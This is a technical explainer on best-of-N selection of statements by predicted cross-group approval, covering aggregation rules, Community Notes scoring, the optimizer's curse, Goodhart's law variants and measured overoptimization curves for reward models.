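# Best-of-N overoptimization in selecting statements by predicted cross-group approval

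## What is best-of-N selection by predicted cross-group approval?

Best-of-N selection by predicted cross-group approval is a method for choosing a text to show to people who disagree. A language model writes many versions of the text, and a second model estimates how much each person would approve of each version. A formula combines those estimates into one score per version, and the system shows the highest-scoring version. Researchers have used the method to draft statements that politically mixed groups might endorse and to write fact-checking notes that readers on opposite sides might both find helpful.

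The score is an estimate, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. This overstatement may grow as the list of versions gets longer. The questions are how fast it grows and whether, beyond some length, people like the chosen text less than they would have liked the winner from a shorter list.

### The procedure

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built an early and well-documented version at DeepMind, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They put participants from the United Kingdom into small groups and asked each person to write a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. The team then prompted Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, with the question and the paragraphs to generate 16 statements. They had fine-tuned Chinchilla on statements that earlier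 participants rated as high in quality. A second model used each participant's paragraph to predict how strongly that participant would agree with each statement, and a formula combined these predictions into one score per statement. Group members then rated their agreement with the top-scoring statement from 1 to 7.

Best-of-N selection means generating N statements, called candidates, for the same question or post and keeping the one with the highest predicted score. The DeepMind study used N = 16. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* defines best-of-N in the same way, as sampling n times and keeping the sample that scores highest on a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to measure than the real goal. The predictor is a model, trained on past human ratings, that estimates how much a given person would approve of a statement. It is a kind of reward model. Reward models score a language model's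 outputs by predicted human preference, usually for one generic rater. The aggregation rule is the formula or voting method that turns predictions for individuals into a score or ranking for the group.

The method can also start from material other than opinions. Supernotes, a framework for the fact-checking programme on the social network X, creates a new note from several that contributors have already proposed for a post. The generation, prediction, aggregation and selection steps are the same.

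### Aggregation rules

Write u₁, …, uₖ for the predicted agreement of the k people in a group. The simplest rule is the mean:

(u₁ + … + uₖ) / k

Economists call it utilitarian. At the other extreme is the minimum, min(u₁, …, uₖ), which scores a statement by its least satisfied reader. It often carries the name of John Rawls, the philosopher who argued for judging social arrangements by the position of the worst-off. Bakker and colleagues treat both as members of one family of welfare functions:

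W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₖ^(1−α)) / k ]^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α, zero or larger, is the degree of inequality aversion. At α = 0 the formula is the mean. At α = 1 it is undefined, so its limit is used instead, which is the geometric mean (the k-th root of the product u₁ × … × uₖ). As α goes to infinity, W approaches the minimum. So α controls how much a low prediction for one person can lower the score of a statement that everybody else likes.

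All of these rules add up or compare scores across people, which makes sense only if a 5 for one person means the same as a 5 for another. Bakker and colleagues assume this for simplicity, but their training data cannot fully ensure it, because they trained the predictor to tell which of two statements the same person preferred. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores doesn't change which statement in each pair scores higher, or how the mean ranks the candidates. But it can change which person is least satisfied, and therefore which statement the minimum selects.

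Ranked voting avoids the assumption because it needs only each person's predicted ranking of the candidates. The Habermas Machine, a later DeepMind system, uses the Schulze method. For every pair of candidates, this method calculates the margin, which is how many more people prefer one to the other. A path from candidate a to candidate b is a chain in which each candidate beats the next, and its strength is the smallest margin along the chain. According to *Split Cycle* (2020), a candidate wins if no rival has a stronger path to it than it has to that rival. In an example election from *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026), b beats a directly with strength 4, but a beats c with strength 12 and c beats b with strength 10. The path from a through c to b has strength 10, so a finishes ahead of b. Indirect paths like this matter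 only when majority preferences form a cycle. A candidate that beats every other head to head is always the sole Schulze winner.

Community Notes, the programme on X, scores notes in a different way. Contributors attach notes to potentially misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper named after the programme's original title, model the rating that rater u gives note n as

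r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The constant μ measures how readily raters in general say "helpful", and the rater intercept iᵤ measures how lenient a particular rater is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place raters and notes on an axis of viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from patterns in the ratings, without party labels. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of the axis and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is the remaining term, the note intercept iₙ. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to be labeled "currently rated helpful".

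Two raters who usually disagree might have factors of +1 and −1. If only the first finds a note helpful, a positive note factor fₙ accounts for both ratings, because it raises the first rater's predicted rating and lowers the second's. If both find the note helpful, no value of fₙ can raise both predictions, so the note's intercept has to rise.

When only one side has rated a note, either the note's intercept or its factor could explain the approval. The fitting procedure favors the factor by penalizing it less. It adds 0.15 times the square of each intercept, but only 0.03 times the square of each factor, to the error it minimizes. Raising the prediction by half a point for a rater whose factor is +1 adds a penalty of 0.0375 through the intercept alone, or 0.0075 through the factor alone. With the rest of the model held fixed, the penalty is smallest when the factor accounts for five-sixths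 of the increase. A note therefore gets a high intercept only if raters with diverse factors call it helpful.

A survey of Twitter users gave some support to this reading. Wojcik and colleagues report that notes selected by matrix factorization scored higher on perceived helpfulness than notes from baseline methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans.

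People had already rated those notes. A statement that a language model has just written has no ratings, so the predictor must estimate them before a system can rank the statement by its intercept. The intercept is then also a prediction, and the predictor's errors affect it.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has written four candidate statements for three people, Ruth, Omar and Tess. The scores are invented and run from 1 to 7 in half-point steps.

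| Candidate | Ruth | Omar | Tess | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 2 | 5.17 | 4.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.67 | 4.66 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.00 | 4.93 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.5 |

The mean selects candidate 1, which two people love and Tess dislikes. The minimum selects candidate 2, which nobody loves, and the geometric mean selects candidate 3. The Schulze method also selects candidate 1, so using a voting rule does not by itself guarantee approval across a divide. Candidate 1 beats every rival by two votes to one because Ruth and Omar both rank it first, however much Tess dislikes it.

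If only Tess's predicted score for candidate 3 changes, from 4 to 5, the candidate's mean becomes 5.33, its geometric mean 5.31 and its minimum 5. Candidate 3 now wins under all three measures, whereas before it won only under the geometric mean. The Schulze method still selects candidate 1 because Ruth's and Omar's rankings have not changed.

Real candidates may vary less than these. In a separate evaluation, Bakker and colleagues compared welfare functions from the family above and found no reliable difference in group members' average or lowest rating.

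### The gap, and when it does harm

Predicted approval is the group score computed from the predictor's outputs. Actual approval is the group score computed from the ratings the people concerned give after reading the statement. The gap is the selected statement's predicted approval minus its actual approval.

Suppose the table holds the ratings that Ruth, Omar and Tess would actually give, and the predictor's only mistake is to give Tess's rating of candidate 3 as 5 instead of 4. Under the mean, the system selects candidate 3, with predicted approval of 5.33, actual approval of 5.00 and a gap of 0.33. Under the minimum, predicted approval is 5, actual approval is 4 and the gap is 1. If the predictor had overrated candidate 3 by one point for all three people, the gap under the mean would also have been 1. Averaging does not reduce a shared error like this, in which the predictions for several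 people are wrong in the same direction.

Subtracting one score from the other requires a common scale. A predictor trained on pairwise comparisons, like the one at DeepMind, returns numbers with no fixed relation to a 1-to-7 rating, so one has to map them onto that scale first. With ranked voting, one also has to choose a number, such as the share of people who prefer the winner to some fixed alternative, before computing the gap.

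The gap between predicted and actual approval can grow even as people get statements they like better. Suppose, with invented figures averaged over many questions, that predicted and actual approval are both 4.5 at N = 1. At N = 16, predicted approval is 5.5 and actual approval is 5.0, so people prefer the result even though the gap has grown. At N = 256, predicted approval is 6.0 but actual approval has dropped to 4.8. Only this last step is overoptimization, in which selection is so strong that predicted approval still rises while actual approval falls. Even then, the group does better than with a single unselected candidate, at 4.5. A designer who sees the gap widen should stop trusting the score as a forecast, and has reason to generate fewer candidates if actual approval falls.

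The Ruth, Omar and Tess case is a small example of the harmful step. With only candidates 1, 2 and 4, selecting by the mean would have picked candidate 1, whose predicted and actual approval are both 5.17. Adding candidate 3 raises the winner's predicted approval to 5.33 but lowers its actual approval to 5.00. This is weak evidence of overoptimization, which is a claim about the average over many questions, because luck can produce such a drop on any single question.

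In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) formalize the distinction. They write the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, keep only cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and examine how the expected value of G changes as m rises. In the benign version, M and G stop being correlated among the top cases, but the expected value of G still rises towards its maximum. In the weak version, it stays below some limit short of the maximum. In the strong version, it falls to its minimum.

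In the benign example, the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more. If the two are independent, the expected goal at a large measured value m is roughly m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). With a goal variance of 2 and a discrepancy variance of 1, the fraction is two-thirds, so when the measure rises by 3 points, the expected goal rises by about 2 and the gap widens by about 1. The gap grows without limit, but the expected goal keeps rising too.

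For the strong case, Majka and El-Mhamdi use a discrepancy between measure and goal that is occasionally enormous and tends to be largest where the goal is low. Selecting for the measure then amounts to selecting for error. Both results assume a threshold that rises without limit, but a rating scale that ends at 7 caps it. The results show that either outcome is possible in a stated model, but do not establish which one a given predictor will produce.

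### Goodhart's law without training

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure tracks a goal under the conditions in which people have checked it, but choosing things for their high scores changes those conditions.

The law applies to best-of-N even though the language model doesn't learn to exploit its score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model until its outputs earn more reward. In best-of-N, the model finishes all 16 candidates before the predictor scores them, and the scores don't change it. But the predictor will overrate some candidates and underrate others. If a system showed one at random, it would pass on errors in both directions, and these could cancel out over many questions. A system that shows the top scorer passes on overestimates more often, because being overrated helps a candidate get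 the top score.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes two mechanisms that fit this setting. "Regressional" Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between measure and goal. "Extremal" Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases so unusual that the correlation no longer holds. Raising N can lead to both, because a longer list gives more chances for an overestimate and is more likely to contain a statement unlike anything in the predictor's training data.

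Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested both best-of-N and reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment to label the training data for a second, imperfect reward model. As with reinforcement learning, optimizing too hard for the imperfect model's score by choosing from too many answers could lower the gold score, even though best-of-N doesn't update the language model that wrote the answers.

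## Why is the winning statement's predicted approval too high?

Suppose a predictor has no favorite kind of statement and makes only random mistakes, as often too high as too low. The winner's score will still be too high on average. A model with two ingredients shows why, and by how much. Write a candidate's predicted approval P as its actual approval A plus an error E:

P = A + E

A and E vary independently among the candidates for one question. Each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero, which represents the average candidate.

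### Independent normal error

Let m(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the winner's predicted approval averages

m(N) × √(Var(A) + Var(E))

A high score is partly high approval and partly luck. As in the benign example of Goodhart's law, the expected split follows the shares of the variance, so a candidate with score P has expected actual approval of P × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(E)). The system chooses by P alone, so the same fraction applies to the winner. Its actual approval averages

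m(N) × Var(A) / √(Var(A) + Var(E))

With both variances equal to 1, half of the winner's score is error:

| N | m(N) | Winner's predicted approval | Winner's actual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gap grows with m(N), which is roughly √(2 ln N) for long lists. This approximation is crude at these lengths, giving 3.72 for N = 1,000. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises the gap and actual approval by about one point each.

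In this model, the gap between predicted and actual approval grows as the list of candidates gets longer, but there is no overoptimization because actual approval also keeps rising slightly. Noise in the predictions does lower the winner's actual approval, which is 1.25 at N = 16, compared with 1.77 under a perfect predictor.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts described the same effect for business projects and oil fields. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen alternative will on average be worth less than its estimate.

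In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) gives a two-step version of the proof that doesn't assume bell curves or independent errors. Let W be the candidate with the highest score and B the one people would actually like most. B's actual approval is at least as high as W's, and W's score is at least as high as B's, so W's score exceeds its actual approval by at least as much as B's does. Because B wasn't chosen for its score, its error averages zero, so on average W's score is at least as high as its actual approval.

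The curse is worst when the alternatives are equally good. In Smith and Winkler's examples, which Ben-Haim reproduces, the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the expected disappointment is 0.85 with three equal alternatives, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. These are values of m(N), because the winner's lead is entirely error. Differences between the alternatives reduce the disappointment, but less than the original paper reported. For three alternatives whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 originally reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a published correction, traced the mistake to their simulation.

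When a language model reliably writes competent statements, people may like all 16 candidates about equally. In that case, the predictor's ranking mostly reflects its prediction errors.

Errors that affect all the candidates alike are less of a problem. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good alternatives whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate has a 75% chance of being too high, because it is too high whenever at least one of the two is. If the errors always agree, the chance is 50% and the average disappointment is zero. Similarly, a predictor that overestimates how agreeable Tess is will overrate every candidate for her by a similar amount. That can cause a gap on her question even at N = 1, but the gap doesn't grow as the list gets longer.

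### The Bayesian remedy

Predictions can be "right on average" in two senses. Smith and Winkler's condition is that the estimates for an alternative with a given true value average out to that value. To trust the winner's score, a designer instead needs candidates with a given score to have actual approval that averages that score. The normal model meets the first condition but not the second, because candidates that score 2.50 have actual approval of 1.25 on average.

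Replacing each score with its posterior mean corrects the overestimate. The posterior mean is the expected actual approval given the score and prior knowledge of how much approval such candidates usually get. In the example, this halves every score, so the winner at N = 16 has a predicted approval of 1.25, which matches its actual approval.

If each score equals the expected actual approval given all the information the predictor uses, selection causes no average gap between predicted and actual approval at any N. Which candidate wins depends only on that same information, so learning that a candidate won gives no reason to lower its estimate. Some winners will get less approval than predicted and others more, but the differences cancel out over many questions.

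Shrinking the scores changes which candidate wins only when the predictor is more reliable for some candidates than for others. Multiplying every score by one half, for example, leaves the winner the same. Suppose actual approval has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A candidate that scores 3.0 with an error variance of 3 has a posterior mean of 0.75, a quarter of its score. Another that scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1 has a posterior mean of 1.0, so it should win despite its lower raw score.

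*Embedded Agency* calls this regressional form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" Ben-Haim objects that the probability distributions have to come from somewhere. They could be estimated from many similar cases at once, a method called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Smith and Winkler used it, and *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post, mentions a similar approach in an article its author co-wrote, published a year after theirs. For statements, the similar cases would be past ratings, and the correction is reliable only to the extent that the statements people rated resemble the new candidates.

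### Calibration on human-written statements

A predictor is calibrated on a set of statements if those it scores at 5 receive an average rating of 5, and likewise for every other score. Suppose a designer confirms this on notes written by Community Notes contributors, then uses the predictor to rank notes written by a language model. The predictor may not be calibrated on the new notes, because calibration depends on the statements being scored as well as on the predictor.

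The spread of quality may differ between human-written notes and the language model's notes. Suppose that among human-written notes actual approval and prediction error both have a variance of 1, so halving the raw scores calibrates them. The language model's notes have the same average and error variance, but their actual approval has a variance of only 0.25. The correct multiplier is then 0.25 / 1.25, or one fifth. If the designer still halves the scores, the winner at N = 16 has a predicted approval of 0.99 and an actual approval of 0.40. At N = 100 the figures are 1.40 and 0.56. A predictor that passed its test on human-written notes still overestimates the winner's approval, and the gap grows with N.

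A cue can also mean something different when a language model writes the note. A person who cites a source and acknowledges the other side's concern has probably taken some care, and readers may approve of the note because of that care. A language model can produce the same phrases without it. A predictor that learned to score these phrases highly would overrate the model's notes in general, and the winner most of all, because the highest-scoring note is likely to contain the most of them.

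There may also be very few human-written notes with scores as high as the best of 1,000 generated ones. Excellent average accuracy over the whole test set can therefore be almost no evidence of accuracy in that range.

Testing the predictor on the language model's own output would help with all of this, but a test that pools many questions can still mislead. Some questions attract agreement regardless of the statement. A predictor that identifies those questions can appear calibrated across the pool even if its ranking of candidates for any one question, which best-of-N relies on, is mostly noise.

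### Variants of Goodhart's law

In the examples so far, actual approval still rises with N, but more slowly than the score. It can fall only if the error is not independent normal noise. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures by cause.

The model P = A + E with normal noise is the regressional variant in "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", which argues that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. A Bayesian correction can still remove the forecast's bias, but the winner's actual approval at N = 16 still averages 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect predictor.

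The extremal variant, in which selection reaches cases too unusual for the old relationship to hold, can arise in two ways. First, the predictor may have learned a simplified relationship, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Suppose the statements in its training data contain at most three sentences conceding something to the other side, and each concession raises approval, so the predictor learns to add half a point per concession. Among 1,000 candidates, one may have nine concessions and get the top score, though everyone finds it spineless. Second, the relationship itself may change past some point, which they call a change in regime. Even a predictor that fits all its training data perfectly will then be wrong beyond that point.

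The causal variant involves features that correlate with approval but don't cause it. In Gao and colleagues' example, informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better. They call this causal Goodhart and expect it to look much like the regressional kind in their experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify it differently, because they reserve "causal" for cases in which somebody intervenes. On their definition, choosing the longest of 16 finished statements can only worsen regressional or extremal effects, whereas telling the language model to write longer statements would be an intervention. In practice, a designer who studies the winners and rewrites the prompt to get more like them has gone from selecting to intervening.

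Their last variant, the adversarial one, requires another party with its own aims. For example, a campaigner might work out which phrases the predictor overrates and plant them in the source material. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might not extend to models that can.

### Heavy-tailed errors

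An extremal failure can make actual approval rise and then collapse as N grows. Suppose the predictor is perfect, except that one candidate in 200 contains something that gives it the top score on the scale, five points above average, when its actual approval is only average. Actual approval among the other candidates has a standard deviation of 1. At N = 16, the list usually contains no faulty candidate, and the winner's mean predicted approval is 2.02 points above average, while its mean actual approval is 1.63 above. At N = 100, the figures are 3.49 and 1.52. At N = 1,000, they are 4.99 and 0.02, because the list almost certainly contains a faulty candidate, so overoptimization occurs even though the scale is capped.

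Mathematicians study a smoother version of this problem using the tails of distributions, which describe how quickly large values become rare. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, also study selection by a threshold that rises without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and has light enough tails, and the true value has no ceiling, the expected true value grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to its overall average, as if there had been no selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

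How much actual approval affects the choice of winner depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. To reach the same score, a statement with one point less of actual approval needs one point more of error. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error above 4 is about 110 times as common as an error above 5, so the statement with more actual approval is much more likely to reach the score, and its advantage grows as the score rises. If errors instead follow a power law, with a tail that shrinks as, say, x to the power −2.5, an error above 4 is only 1.75 times as common as one above 5. An error above 99 is only 1.03 times as common as one above 100, so at scores that high, actual approval hardly affects which statement wins.

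Ratings have a ceiling, so results for a bounded goal fit statements better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, which lie on the border between light and heavy tails, the goal rises as selection gets stricter and then levels off. With power-law errors, it rises, falls sharply, and returns to its level without selection. They suggest that even when measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% could be counterproductive, which corresponds to picking the best of only about seven candidates. This is a rough warning for unfavorable errors, not a general limit. In another of their examples, where the goal also has a power-law tail, the harm begins only at about the top one in four million.

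Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models' scores have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. One reward model's scores were ambiguous on the random text but looked roughly normal on the generated text. A smaller reward model's scores on random text also looked roughly normal. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the study measured scores rather than errors, and 16,000 samples can easily miss a fault that occurs once in a million. Both were ordinary reward models, so the results don't directly concern predictions of cross-group approval.

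### Errors that depend on actual approval

If those errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why the gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, though they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

They give an example in which dependence alone does the damage. True value follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero for very good and very bad cases, but for those within one standard deviation of the average it is normal with a variance of 4. The predictor is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. Now select by score. By direct calculation, cases scoring above 1, the top 37%, have an average true value of 0.74. For those scoring above 2, the top 14%, the average is 0.57, and for the 1.8% scoring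 above 4 it is 0.32. A mediocre statement with a lucky error can reach 4 far more easily than a statement that deserves a 4, so mediocre statements take over the top of the list. (Kwa and colleagues give the eventual limit as 0. The densities imply a slow recovery to 1, the upper edge of the mediocre range, because cases near that edge need a little less luck. In either case selection stops well short of the best statements.)

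Selection could also favor unusual text if the predictor is least certain about it. Among 1,000 candidates, the unusual statements would have the widest range of prediction errors, so they would win disproportionately often, even if people found them no better than the rest.

A feature can also raise the score and lower approval at the same time. Vague wording might do so, if the predictor takes it for moderation and readers take it for evasion. In the normal model, this adds a negative covariance c between approval and error. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the expected goal at a high score m is then approximately

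m × (Var(A) + c) / (Var(A) + Var(E) + 2c)

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, if approval has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. The winner at N = 16 then has a predicted approval of 2.50 but an actual approval of −0.63, so the group would have been better off with a random candidate. The fraction is the same at every score, so in this model actual approval either rises or falls steadily as predicted approval increases. It can rise and then fall only if the relationship between the two changes at higher scores, as it does with the nine concessions.

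### When good answers win the tail

A heavy tail in the scores is not always harmful, because the high scores might belong to good answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics problems. Best-of-N succeeds on these when the top correct response scores higher than the top incorrect one. As N grows, both top scores rise, and the group with the stronger upper tail eventually has the higher one.

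If the scores in both groups are normal, each group's maximum is roughly its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 log N). At small N the means matter most, while at large N the standard deviations do. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the more variable scores. The maxima cross at about

N* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

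N* is very sensitive to the inputs. If correct responses score one point higher on average, N* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. If instead incorrect responses have the higher mean but correct ones have more variable scores, accuracy falls at first and recovers later as N grows.

When the scores of correct responses have a stronger tail than those of incorrect ones, accuracy approaches 100% as N grows, even if the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues, whose catastrophic result requires the true value to have a lighter tail than the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the measure remains excellent when goal and error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail.

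Yano and colleagues scored responses from 2,878 pairings of a problem and a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had more variable scores, the combination that leads to a decline. Their theory doesn't yet cover open-ended writing, where approval comes in degrees and there is no answer key. Applying it to statements would require setting a threshold for actual approval and checking whether candidates below it get more variable scores than those above it.

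## What do measured curves in N look like?

Measuring how actual approval changes with N would require people to rate the winner at every N, over many questions. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a gold model in place of the people, and their 2022 curves remain the usual starting point. Later experiments have used larger gold models or questions with an answer key.

### The gold-model experiment

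The gold model had 6 billion parameters. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, the team labeled the one with the higher gold score as better. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each proxy then picked the answer it scored highest out of N, with N up to 1,000, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

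The winner's gold score first rose with N and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with

R = d(α − βd)

R is the winner's average gold score, measured in standard deviations from the average unselected answer. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the language model's ordinary output and the selected output.

KL divergence measures how much selection changes what the system shows. For each text, divide its probability of being the winner by its probability of being written in a single attempt, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the texts that win. Selection from N candidates makes a text at most N times as likely, so the divergence cannot exceed log N. The usual expression for it is slightly lower:

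KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This expression gives 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. It is exact only if the language model never repeats a text and no two texts get the same score. Otherwise it is an upper bound, although Gao and colleagues used it as an exact value. For example, if a model always writes the same statement, choosing among 16 identical candidates changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0, not 1.84. Models rarely repeat a whole paragraph word for word, so the bound is usually close for statements of that length.

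### A numerical illustration

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.35, the fitted curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 1.43, or about N = 20.

| N | KL | d | Fitted gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.36 |

The curve is flat near its peak, and any N from 12 to 37 gives a score of at least 0.70. The score then declines slowly, and the winner doesn't become worse than a random candidate until N reaches about 9,500.

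The peak's location is much more sensitive to β than its height is. Lowering β from 0.35 to 0.25 moves the peak from about N = 20 to about N = 150. Halving β from 0.35 to 0.175 moves the peak to about N = 9,500 but only doubles its height. An experiment that stopped at N = 50 would find a fall if β were 0.35 and a steady rise at either lower value.

The formula's two terms correspond roughly to two of the Goodhart variants. In the model with independent normal errors, actual approval grows with m(N), which is roughly proportional to d for long lists. That model therefore produces a term like αd, and actual approval never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the other term, −βd², mostly to extremal Goodhart.

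### What moved the curve

Gao and colleagues chose the fitted form after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, however, so their law describes actual quality, as measured by the gold model, but doesn't predict the gap between proxy and gold scores.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores held up better under strong selection. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size barely did better than chance, and selecting by their scores gained little. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

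The size of the language model that wrote the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its unselected answers were already better. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If this carries over to statements, using a better model would improve the candidates but wouldn't make it safe to rank more of them. The evidence is limited because Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes.

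The experiment may also make selection look safer than it is. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 language models, so they may share errors. If they overrate the same kind of answer, selecting for it also raises the gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't capture any mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

### Curves with an answer key

Questions with a known correct answer avoid that problem because no second reward model is needed to judge the result. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tests best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, using a reward model called OASST to choose among answers from several language models. As N grew, accuracy first rose above that of a single unselected answer and then declined, while the reward model's score for the winner kept rising. This is overoptimization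 in the full sense, although the goal was correctness rather than approval.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how far accuracy fell, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model, OASST again as the reward model, and N up to 512. By N = 512, accuracy had fallen from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500 (a harder set of mathematics problems), and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two newer reward models of comparable size, so the pattern isn't specific to OASST.

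The same language model and reward model thus lost about a tenth of their peak accuracy on one task and nine-tenths on another. This is a reason not to choose N for a statement-writing system by copying a value that worked on another task, even with the same models.

Part of the explanation may be how often the language model writes a good answer at all. Huang and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any selection method in the worst case. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on the language model's ordinary answers. If the good answers are ones that the model writes once in C attempts, the selected answer can fall short of them by at least

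¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 100 and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.25. Statements that satisfy both sides of a bitter dispute may be rare in this way, so a predictor's good average accuracy would be weak evidence that it scores them accurately.

### How training data limits the gain

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined more closely how the height of the peak depends on the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, estimated the winner's gold score for values of N up to 8,192, and noted the highest average.

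That peak rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak height, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%. √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies with error-free labels, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, about a third of which were reversed. Returns diminish quickly under either form. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

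Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution and the system learns about them only through M comparisons. The gain from selection then cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More selection can bring more gain until K reaches log(1 + 2pM), after which the amount of data limits the gain. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1 when N is large, so the number of candidates worth ranking grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

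The bound can explain why a curve levels off, but not why it falls. The part of the proof that shows how closely a system can approach the bound uses the expected true reward given the data as its proxy, which is also the posterior mean in the Bayesian remedy. Stronger selection on this proxy cannot lower the expected true reward. The falls in the experiments with answer keys therefore suggest that the reward models' scores were not calibrated in this way on the winning answers.

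For cross-group approval, there may be few relevant comparisons. A predictor might be trained on 300,000 ratings, of which only a small number concern the dispute at hand or come from people on its less active side. In this model, p is then small, and the limit is much lower than one would expect from the total number of ratings. Aouad and colleagues did not test this case. Their prompts came from a broad mix of chatbot requests, and they leave human preferences for future work.

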